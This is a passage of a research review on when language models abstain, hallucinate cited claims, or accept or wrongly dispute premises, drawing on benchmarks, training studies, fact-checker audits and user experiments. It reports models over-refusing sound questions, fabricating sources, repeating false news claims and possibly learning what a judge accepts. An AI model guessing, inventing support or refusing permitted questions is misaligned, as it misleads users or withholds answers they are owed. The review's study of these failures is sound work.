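No search can find the winner of an election in 2075 or the number of eggs a tiger lays. *Over-Searching* tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the premise is false or a detail is missing. Each model answered with and without a search tool:

| Result | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
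| Correct on answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstained on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Abstained when nobody knows the answer | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Abstained on false premises | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Abstained when a detail is missing | 27.7% | 22.0% |

The paper describes the overall changes as a 24% gain in accuracy and a 12.8% loss in abstention. These are relative changes. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 13.3 and abstention fell by 7.

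Most of the fall in abstention came from Hermes3-3B, a small open model that abstained on more than half of the unanswerable questions without search and on 27.5% with it. The other eight models' average abstention rate fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, so with search they still answered about half of the questions they should have declined. One of the eight, Kimi K2, improved slightly. These results are good evidence that search doesn't make models better at abstaining, though they only weakly support the claim that it makes them much worse.

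The documents a search returns explain part of this. People write far more about what is known than about what is not, and only 13% to 22% of the documents found for the unanswerable questions suggested that the question had no answer. The six models in this part of the study abstained on 89% to 99% of the questions when every document suggested this, but on only 16% to 20% when every document seemed to support an answer. In the *Search Engines Never Say No* experiment, the tool's message gave the models a sign that the question had no answer, which ordinary search results usually lack.

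Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after several answerable ones, while its abstention held steady or improved slightly after several unanswerable ones. Someone who has had several good answers from a chatbot may therefore be more likely to get a bad answer to an unanswerable question.

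Thakur and colleagues found that search helped much more, but their questions were about items missing from a particular wiki, and the models had instructions to say so if the wiki lacked the answer. A search can reveal that kind of gap, but if a user asks what dose to give their dog without stating its weight, a search can't supply the weight and may return pages of typical doses that make a definite answer look well supported. In both studies, models abstained less when they could search repeatedly than when they searched only once.

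### Long answers with sources

Older tests of long factual answers have become too easy. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 models make unsupported claims only about 1% of the time on LongFact, a test built on well-documented topics. So they made a harder test, *HalluHard*, from 950 opening questions about law, medicine, scientific research and programming. A second model writes two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test must cite a source for every factual claim.

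A judge model then finds the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and marks a sample of claims. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist, is cited wrongly or does not support the claim. For example, one model cited the real paper on SimpleQA for the statement that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper says that the answers should not change over time. For programming, the judge marks the whole response and looks for invented packages and functions. These are the average hallucination rates:

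| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 58.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 71.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-5-nano without reasoning | 85.1% | Not tested |

Larger and newer models did better here, unlike on AbstentionBench, probably because the tests measure different abilities. A model that has learned more about medical guidelines can support more of its claims about them, but that knowledge does not help it detect that the user left out a patient's weight.

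Reasoning helped GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but not DeepSeek's model, and more reasoning was not always better. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Search mostly solved the problem of invented sources. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a missing or incorrect source from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. It was less effective at making claims match their sources. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues attribute some of these mismatches to PDFs that the models could find but not open. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists will miss most of the remaining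 errors.

These rates count true claims with the wrong citation as hallucinations, so they are not rates of false statements. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while they agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The models date from late 2025, and Fan and colleagues' results don't include the newer models used in the other tests, so current models may well do better.

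More importantly, the questions in *HalluHard* generally have answers, because the researchers wrote them from real papers, guidelines and exams. A model fails by adding details it can't support, rather than by answering a question it should have declined. This is closer to the example of the doubtful claim in a good biography than to the example of Orwell and *Tom Sawyer*.

Fan and colleagues studied abstention separately, with 350 short questions about paintings and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented works than about the obscure ones, for which they more often made up details. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is absent from a model's training data, while an obscure one appears just enough to prompt a guess. Anthropic's finding about half-familiar names supports this explanation. A test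 made up of invented names and titles can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

The models abstained much more on these short questions than in the long conversations. A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience therefore doesn't show that a model will rarely hallucinate in long answers. When a question asks for one fact, the model has an obvious point at which to decline, whereas in a long answer it can fill a gap with a plausible sentence and move on.

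### Which kinds of question have improved

Models have improved most on short questions that ask for a fact they haven't learned or a single figure missing from a document. Some now decline nearly every time they lack the answer, although the model with the most knowledge still often guesses. Larger models and search have also made long answers better supported, at least when the question has an answer.

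There is much less evidence of progress on questions with a missing detail. Models did worst on these questions in *Over-Searching*, and search did not help. The early stages of Tülu 3's training made performance on them worse. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly recent model, also rarely asked for missing details in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. False premises remain a problem too, since reasoning models accepted many of them in Sathyanathan and colleagues' test.

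The gap in the evidence is wider for long answers. The studies by Mohammadi and by Khoeurn and colleagues were too small to rank current models. No large test appears to have given the latest models questions with missing details, false premises or unknown answers, allowed long replies, and scored both what the models invented and what they needlessly withheld. AbstentionBench covers the right kinds of question, but its published results are for old models and its judge gives each response a single yes or no. Published results don't yet show how often Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon would invent a missing detail such as the dog's weight.

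## Whether models can learn to abstain without losing good answers

The two explanations for why models guess lead to different predictions. If models guess because they are rewarded for it, giving some credit for abstaining should get them to stop. If they already register that a question is unanswerable, a little training should be enough to get them to abstain. Several teams tested these ideas in 2026, and most also measured the effect on questions the models could answer, which would reveal any over-abstention.

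### Credit for giving up

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 1 point for succeeding at a task, 0 for an error and *c*, a value between 0 and 1, for a fallback. A fallback is any safe way of giving up, such as replying "I don't know" or undoing changes to a database. To maximize its expected score, a model should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above *c*. This is Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule with the points rescaled.

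They train with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A program only needs to check the answers, so nobody has to label problems as too hard. Let *S*, *F* and *E* be the probabilities of success, fallback and error on a problem. The obvious goal is to maximize the average score:

*S* + *c* × *F*

Attempts to teach models to abstain without losing good answers often failed. In one test, a small neural network could either solve a maze or go to a safe square that was much easier to reach. When the safe square was worth 0.4 points, the network learned within a few training steps to go there every time and stopped solving mazes. When it was worth 0.1, the network stopped going there. At 0.2, close to the network's initial success rate, it continued to do both but soon stopped improving.

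A model that solves 20% of mazes early in training averages 0.2 points when it tries and gets 0.4 when it gives up. Training therefore teaches it to give up, even on mazes it could have learned to solve. Once it almost always gives up, nearly all its attempts get the same score, so training has almost no score differences to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal that would move the model out of this state shrinks in proportion to the probability the model still gives to other outcomes.

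Other teams had the same problem. *KARL* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 1 point for a right answer to a factual question, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and reports that models trained this way often end up abstaining on everything. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), two standard rewards for well-calibrated confidence led Qwen3-4B to abstain on about 99% of maths problems, up from 3% before training. A third reward lowered the rate to under 1%. One likely reason for the 99% rate is that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving no answer and reporting zero confidence.

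### An objective that does not collapse

Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes:

(1 − *c*) × log *S* + *c* × log(1 − *E*)

The first term rewards success and the second rewards avoiding errors. The logarithms matter most when a good outcome has become rare, because they keep the incentive to recover it from fading. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and the model almost always gives up. If its success rate doubles from 1% to 2% at the expense of fallbacks, the average score rises by only 0.006, but the new objective rises by 0.42. Doubling the rate from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the average score by only 0.0006 but still raises the new objective by 0.42.

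The drawback of this stability is that the new objective can lead a model to attempt problems it should skip to maximize its average score. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem succeed with probability *p*, and it can't tell in advance which ones will. The new objective is highest if the model always tries when *p* is at least *c*, and otherwise tries with probability (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *p*). With *c* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.5, the model would try 40% of the time, even though its average score would be highest if it never tried.

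The method also needs some successes to learn from. In the maze test with *c* at 0.8, it too collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not with 64.

For the main test, the researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on maths problems. Each problem came with one of five instructions, from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses, and the value of *c* matched the instruction. These are the larger model's results on AIME, a difficult American maths contest for high school students. The figures marked "about" assume that the model answered every problem when told to always try:

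| Instruction | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always attempt an answer (*c* = 0) | about 21% | 79.1% | about 0% |
| Be careful and avoid guessing (*c* = 0.8) | about 18% | 8.9% | about 73% |

Errors fell by 70 percentage points, while right answers fell by 3.1 points. This result is good evidence that rewards drive guessing, and it comes from the kind of training experiment that Kalai and colleagues' work lacked. However, the model lost about one in seven of its right answers, and about a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

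The model's written reasoning often included a reason for abstaining. On a problem about drawing marbles from an urn, it derived a fraction where the answer had to be a whole number, wrote that it had probably made a mistake, and replied "I don't know".

A fallback can even help a model succeed more often. When the researchers trained another version of Qwen3-4B to play Minesweeper, a fallback worth 0.5 raised its success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. They suggest that learning to play safe led the model to positions where the puzzle was easier to finish.

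Another way to prevent collapse is to adjust the reward for abstaining to each question. If a model gets a question right in a share *p* of its attempts, *TIAR* (2026) gives 1 − 2*p* points for abstaining, so abstaining earns 1 point on a question the model never gets right and loses 1 point on one it always gets right. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the break-even point stays at *p* = 50%, but the incentive to answer or abstain grows stronger further from it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also reduces the reward when a model refuses more often than its ability justifies. Arora and colleagues tried a simpler adjustment, based on the model's overall success rate, but Qwen3-4B learned to fall back in about 30% of training attempts and then abruptly stopped.

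### From hard problems to unanswerable ones

GracefulRL taught the models to give up on problems that were too hard for them, but those problems all had answers. Arora and colleagues tested whether this caution carried over to unanswerable questions by giving the 4B model 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, 45% of them unanswerable. Its average F1 for abstaining rose from 0.472 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, scored 0.590.

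This suggests some transfer, but a model that always abstained would score about 0.62 on these questions taken together. The comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over 20 collections. The grading also differed, since a program looked for GracefulRL's set phrase, "I don't know", while a judge model assessed the ordinary model's replies.

Arora and colleagues point out that AbstentionBench does not separate questions that nobody can answer from questions that are too hard for the model. If GracefulRL answers "I don't know" to a hard but answerable science question, as it was trained to, AbstentionBench counts the reply as a mistake. GracefulRL also gets full credit for answering "I don't know" to a question with a false premise that needs correcting.

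### One payphone problem

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) supports the second prediction by showing that training on a single problem can change when a model abstains. The problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the rate after the sixteenth minute, but not the rate before it.

Their method uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, receives the problem with a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information allows it and abstain otherwise. The other, the student, receives only the problem. The student generates 32 responses, and training moves its probability for each next token closer to the teacher's. After ten rounds, the student is used without the instruction. Neither copy receives a correct answer or a label marking the problem as unanswerable.

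Li and Gu tested three sizes of Qwen3 on 744 questions about maths, history and science, 404 of which lacked necessary information. These are the percentages handled correctly:

| Model | Questions | Untrained | Untrained, with the instruction | Trained on 1,120 problems | Trained on one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Answerable | 84.7 | 82.6 | 85.3 | 83.8 |
| 1.7B | Unanswerable | 53.5 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 64.1 |
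| 4B | Answerable | 90.6 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 87.1 |
| 4B | Unanswerable | 47.0 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 86.1 |
| 8B | Answerable | 92.1 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 89.1 |
| 8B | Unanswerable | 47.8 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 85.9 |

The two larger models did better when trained on one problem than on a mix of 1,120 answerable and unanswerable problems. Li and Gu explain that the student and teacher already agree on answerable problems, so the student learns little from them.

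A control experiment shows that the missing information mattered. After training on data with the sentence giving the opening rate restored, the 4B model handled only 45.8% of the unanswerable questions correctly, slightly fewer than before training.

Training seems to have changed the model's answers more than its ability to recognize unanswerable questions. Before training, the 4B model's reasoning identified the gap in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but in 42.7% of those cases the model still gave an unsupported answer. Training cut this to 4.5%. A classifier built on the untrained model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training, with an AUROC of about 0.96, as the control view predicts. The gain in correct abstentions was much larger than with Nguyen and colleagues' circuit-based decision rule.

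The teacher's instruction already describes the desired behaviour, and the training mainly makes the student follow it unprompted, so learning from "one example" is less surprising than it sounds. The method therefore needs a model that already responds to such an instruction. The choice of problem also matters. On the 4B model, the payphone problem did better than all six others tested. Four of those raised overall accuracy to between 82% and 84%, about the same as the instruction alone, and two barely helped. A developer who picked a problem at random should expect a smaller gain than the table shows.

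Li and Gu also found that longer training on one problem gradually increased needless abstention on difficult science questions. Their unanswerable questions all lacked information, so the results don't cover questions with false premises.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing reasoning models with people. The 83 human participants spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones, although they usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

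The researchers therefore rewarded models for stopping once they had noticed the gap. If the reasoning has *n* sentences and sentence *k* is the first to mention missing information, the reward is:

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*

Suppose a model correctly abstains, and its fifth sentence points out a detail missing from the question. The response scores 0.625 if it runs to 20 sentences and 0.917 if it stops after six. A model could also raise its score by mentioning the missing detail later, but the four models in the study mostly wrote shorter responses.

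Three of these models had about 4 billion parameters and one had 8 billion. The researchers tested them on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, a set of school maths problems, some with a number missing. The share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained rose by about 15 to 18 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A plain length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points.

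But rewarding only correct responses, with no bonus for brevity, also improved abstention, with a loss of only 2 points. The training questions had labels, so this simpler reward already gave credit for abstaining at the right time. These results therefore only partly support the title's claim that efficient reasoning improves abstention. The clear benefit of the brevity bonus was that it shortened reasoning by 44% on average, which makes a model cheaper to run. The same judge model supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts.

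### When caution spreads to good questions

These studies report small losses on answerable questions, but other training has caused larger ones. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, gave Qwen2.5-3B each question with increasing amounts of evidence. A version trained to refuse when unsure answered only 57% of questions once the text contained just enough evidence. Their own method trains the model on the whole sequence so that it learns when to switch from refusing to answering. The resulting model abstained in 93% of cases before the evidence was sufficient and answered in 83% once it was.

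Correcting false premises can have even worse side effects. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* compared ways of making models challenge false premises, and measured how often they also challenged sound ones. It also estimated how common false premises are in practice by labelling 100 questions that people had put to ChatGPT, and found them in about 13%.

That share makes a large difference. The table applies it to the study's results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash on CREPE, whose Reddit questions usually need long answers. It shows what would happen with 100 questions, 13 of them with a false premise:

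| Method | False premises missed entirely | Sound questions disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 3 | 0 |
| Use a system prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 2 | 10 |
| First decide whether the question contains a false assumption | 2 | 52 |

The last method would correct one or two more mistakes but would dispute more than half of the 87 sound questions. The main cause was unreliable fact-checking. Gemini rejected at least 93% of the false premises from questions about cancer but accepted only 13% to 33% of the true ones, depending on the evidence and settings. Web search didn't solve this, though Gemini with search accepted 76% of the true premises in a test of simple facts.

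Training could make the problem worse. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on ordinary science questions and cancer questions that all had false premises, it treated every sound cancer question in the test as mistaken, presumably because it had learned to associate cancer with false premises. When it was trained on CREPE questions with and without false premises, it ignored false premises about as often as before.

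The study does not show that checking premises makes answers less accurate, because a reply to a sound question got the top mark if it answered without disputing the question, even if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash also did the grading, though it matched human graders well in a separate check. The effect on sound questions can also vary. On the cancer questions, the tuned prompt cut the share of false premises that Gemini ignored from 69% to 49%, and replies to 96% of sound questions still got the top mark.

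### How the balance depends on use

A cautious model is worth more where unanswerable questions are common. Li and Gu's 4B model lost 3.5 percentage points on answerable questions and gained 39.1 on unanswerable ones. For every 1,000 questions, that would mean:

| Share of unanswerable questions | Good answers lost | Extra unanswerable questions handled correctly | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 | 4 | −31 |
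| 5% | 33 | 20 | −14 |
| 10% | 32 | 39 | +8 |
| 20% | 28 | 78 | +50 |
| 50% | 18 | 196 | +178 |

(The net gains come from unrounded figures.)

The training is worthwhile if more than about 8% of questions are unanswerable. In Li and Gu's test the share was 54%, so the model looks much more useful there than it would be to someone who rarely leaves a detail out of a question.

In the table, a lost good answer and a mishandled unanswerable question count as equally bad. If the second were five times as bad, which is plausible for a question about a drug dose, the training would do more good than harm once more than about 2% of questions were unanswerable. A developer therefore needs to estimate the share of unanswerable questions and the harm from each kind of failure before deciding how cautious to make a model. GracefulRL's instructions are useful because they let the same model be more cautious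 for a pharmacist than for a quiz player.

### What this leaves open for long answers

Almost all of this evidence comes from short answers. In the maths tests a model gave a number or said "I don't know", and in Sato and colleagues' study it gave a short phrase or an abstention marker. The CREPE tests use questions that need explanations, but they score only how a reply treats the premise. Selective abstraction and the training methods of Liu and Wang and of Luo and colleagues apply to long answers, but the researchers did not test them on a set of questions known to be unanswerable.

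*Abstain-R1* (2026) comes closer to what a long answer needs. It trains a 3B model to decline an unanswerable question and then ask for the missing information or identify it. That would suit the admissions assistant's question about the grade average. But the model would refuse the dog owner's question and ask for the weight without giving the dosing rule. Arora and colleagues' three outcomes also lack a separate category for partial answers.

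The missing test is to train one model with several rewards that give partial answers more credit than bare refusals and penalize each invented claim, then compare the results with the same model without this training, given a good instruction. Each request would need a reply of several paragraphs and would come in two versions, with and without one necessary detail. A second set would pair true premises with false ones. For every part of a reply, graders would record whether the model answered it with support, invented an answer, admitted the gap or withheld something it could have said. The prednisone question would make a good pair, with and without the dog's weight. If the reply requests the weight even when the user has given it, the model has learned to hedge rather than to detect what is missing.

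## What over-confident answers mean for the people who rely on them

People ask chatbots about a news story, a benefit or a tax allowance and act on the reply, usually without knowing how often the model declines to answer. Fact-checkers and consumer groups have begun to test chatbots on such questions. Researchers have also tested whether readers can tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one.

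### Fewer refusals, more false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims online, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts give each chatbot 30 prompts, three per claim: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation. They count a reply as a debunk if it refutes the claim, as a non-response if it declines to judge, and as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even with a warning to be cautious.

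NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the non-response rate of ten chatbots fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, while the rate at which they repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate of false claims at just over 28% for 11 chatbots.

NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. It says chatbots that used to cite their training cutoff or avoid sensitive topics began to answer from whatever they found online, including stories planted by Russian propagandists. That is plausible, but comparing two dates can't separate the effect of search from that of everything else the companies changed. Some of the earlier caution probably reflected company policy, not a lack of knowledge. In *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*,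 Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024) put 100 questions about the UK election to three chatbots. Google's Gemini often declined to answer, while ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity generally answered.

The rate of false claims also swings a great deal from month to month, as NewsGuard's June 2025 report and its July 2025 monitor show. Some figures below follow from the others in their row:

| Audit | False claims | Non-responses | Debunks | Fail rate |
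|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

False claims rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, almost as much as they rose over the whole year. Each audit has only ten claims, so one or two persuasive ones can change the average a lot. The fall in non-responses is steadier and easier to believe.

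The chatbots all answered every prompt, but they differed in how often they repeated false claims. TechBriefly (2025) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic's Claude did so in 10% of its answers (about 3 of the 30 prompts) and Inflection's Pi in 57% (about 17).

These rates also don't measure how often a chatbot will mislead its users. Every prompt concerns a false claim, but only a quarter of the forum questions in CREPE had a false premise. A third of the prompts also try to extract misinformation, and someone who writes such a prompt is unlikely to be fooled by the reply.

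The last column has a different problem, which is that it counts refusals and false claims equally. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) defines the fail rate as the share of replies that either repeat a false claim or decline to answer. By that measure the chatbots improved over the year, from 49% to 35%. An unsure chatbot can lower its fail rate only by answering, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticize. Whether the chatbots improved overall depends on how much worse a false claim is than a refusal. Non-responses fell by 31 percentage points and false claims rose by 17, so the chatbots got worse if repeating a false claim does more than about 1.8 times (31 ÷ 17) as much harm as declining to answer.

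NewsGuard counts "I don't know" as a failure because the claims it tests are provably false. Correcting such a claim is better than declining to answer, especially for a user who already believes it. But a fail rate that counts both faults equally hides a shift from declining to answer to repeating false claims, the change that matters most to someone who trusts the answer.

### Chatbots compared with search results

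*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from the American broadcaster NPR, is more encouraging. In the summer of 2026, NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots and four search engines.

NPR checked whether each chatbot reply opened with an accurate answer or a challenge to the premise, analysed the claim accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It counted a reply as a debunk if it did all three, a complete failure if it did none, and "muddled" otherwise. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six corrected the question when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

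They also failed less often than search results did. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link on it repeated the false story. That is generous to search engines, because a reader may well click a bad link on a page that passed. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" replies still gave useful context.

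The comparison also made chatbots look better than they were, since it left out the muddled replies. In one of these, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. This mistake requires an answer long enough to bury a caveat, so it has no equivalent on a search page.

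The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot held more true beliefs and fewer false ones afterwards, and that they improved about as much as people who used internet search. The study covered one country and one election, and the sessions were short, but it suggests that a chatbot which answers everything does not necessarily leave its users worse informed.

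### One answer for four nations

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests more ordinary questions. For its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (autumn 2026), it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, scoring them for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

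Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But several chatbots gave outdated rules as current. Several also gave a single answer for the whole UK on matters where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules.

Suppose a pregnant woman asks whether she can get the Sure Start Maternity Grant, a payment that is not available in Scotland. Her intent is unclear because the right answer depends on where she lives, which she has not said. A confident "yes" can be right only if she lives outside Scotland, but the reply doesn't mention that condition. She may not realize that the rule depends on where she lives, so she has no reason to add that detail.

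This gap is easier to deal with than the dog's missing weight because there are only four nations. A chatbot could give the rule for each, or say that its answer is for England and let the user correct that assumption, without refusing or asking a further question.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, found similar mistakes when it tested models on public services. Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the grant was available in Scotland. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines what return it must file and when. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models attempted every query and rarely admitted ignorance.

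Ordinary questions can also contain false premises. The consumer group Which? asked chatbots how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, when the limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could lead someone to break the tax rules. These British tests are too small to show how often such errors happen, but they don't depend on propaganda or on prompts written to mislead.

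### Why length matters to readers

A reader can catch a bad answer only by noticing something wrong with it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, tested how well people do this. They showed 122 people answers with the models' usual explanations, 40 questions each, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these ratings with the models' own confidence, taken from the probabilities the models gave to their answers. These are the AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5:

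| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' explanations left out information the models had about their own reliability. The models answered only about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and people mostly overestimated their accuracy on these questions.

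In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. Depending on the model, the long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and how sure the model was, with a median of about nine words. People trusted the answers more as the explanations got longer, but they became no better at spotting errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies.

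Readers have some reason to trust longer answers. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that models that wrote longer legal answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But much of the extra text was headings, background and points that nobody disputed. Expert answers averaged 536 words and Claude Sonnet 4.6's about 2,320, while GPT-5.5 came second for accuracy with about 990. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, however, the model's chosen answer did not change with the length of the explanation, so people had no basis for trusting the longer explanations more.

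The content of a longer answer may matter more than its length. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate claims before and after reading an AI response. Responses with several facts, statistics and sources changed more minds than responses with one fact and one source. The AI was always right on factual claims, so persuasion raised participants' accuracy on them from 63% to 80%, but an invented statistic might persuade people just as well.

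*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no link between the average length of the answers people received and how much the answers persuaded them. The study did not deliberately vary length, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that did, but it is still a reason not to assume that longer answers are more persuasive.

In answers of several paragraphs, which none of these experiments used, readers also have to work out which part to doubt. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 daily chatbot users mark the doubtful passages in long answers. Some could not decide how much text to highlight, and one "was not sure whether I was actually uncertain about this part". On unfamiliar subjects, they tended to feel a general unease without doubting any particular claim. Very specific details often made them suspicious. Wu and colleagues' results might suggest the opposite, but these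 readers had been asked to look for problems. Mei and colleagues then built a tool that picks out the passages most worth checking and explains why. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient than confidence markings alone.

### Hedges, questions and borrowed confidence

People respond to hedges. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am not sure" lowered trust and "I am sure" raised it. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's real confidence, people's trust better matched the model's accuracy. But their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. A hedge is most useful to someone who can check another source.

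Hedging every answer would be a mistake. Wu and colleagues found that hedged responses moved people's beliefs 10.6 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.6 for a neutral tone and 13.2 for an emphatic one. People moved away from the AI's position, which was the right answer on the factual claims, in 23% of cases when the response was hedged and 18% when it was neutral.

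Asking the user for a missing detail also has a side effect. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant to plan things such as taking a trip or installing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three responses broke one of the stated requirements, for instance by proposing a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the user needed it within one.

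People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing each response (55 seconds, compared with 81 for the others). They accepted more of the correct responses unchanged (76%, compared with 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52%, compared with 39%). The questions therefore made people more likely to accept responses, with little sign that they made people better at telling good responses from bad. People who had answered questions accepted faulty responses more often when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it did not (43%).

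An owner who has just provided the dog's missing weight may likewise check the resulting dose less carefully, so the assistant should show the calculation.

An assistant that never says "I don't know" may also make its users less willing to say it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped suspending judgement, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing mistakes helped, but they still suspended judgement far less often than people without AI. The experiment shows that people can't be relied on to be cautious when an assistant isn't, but it can't show how much harm AI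 does in ordinary use, where its advice is often right.

### What a refusal costs

Needless refusals also leave users worse off, and users dislike them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals. A company that tunes its chatbot for satisfaction would therefore have a reason to let it guess. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but people still preferred an assistant that never refused.

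People doing serious work can be more forgiving of a model that says it doesn't know. According to *Learning from AVA* (2026), most users of AVA, an assistant for policy and development research, welcomed an honest "I don't know". One user called it "half of the answer", but another said that if AVA kept giving that response, "I'm just going to go and use Google".

When a question is unanswerable, a chatbot needs to tell the user that something is missing from its reply. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which reviews research on refusing harmful requests, reports that people prefer a reply with safe general information to a flat refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) calls such a reply "partial compliance" and notes that it gives an illusion of compliance, because it never mentions that anything is missing. That may suit a dangerous request, but if a chatbot responds to the question about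 the maternity grant with general facts about benefits and doesn't mention that the rules differ, the user may think she has her answer.

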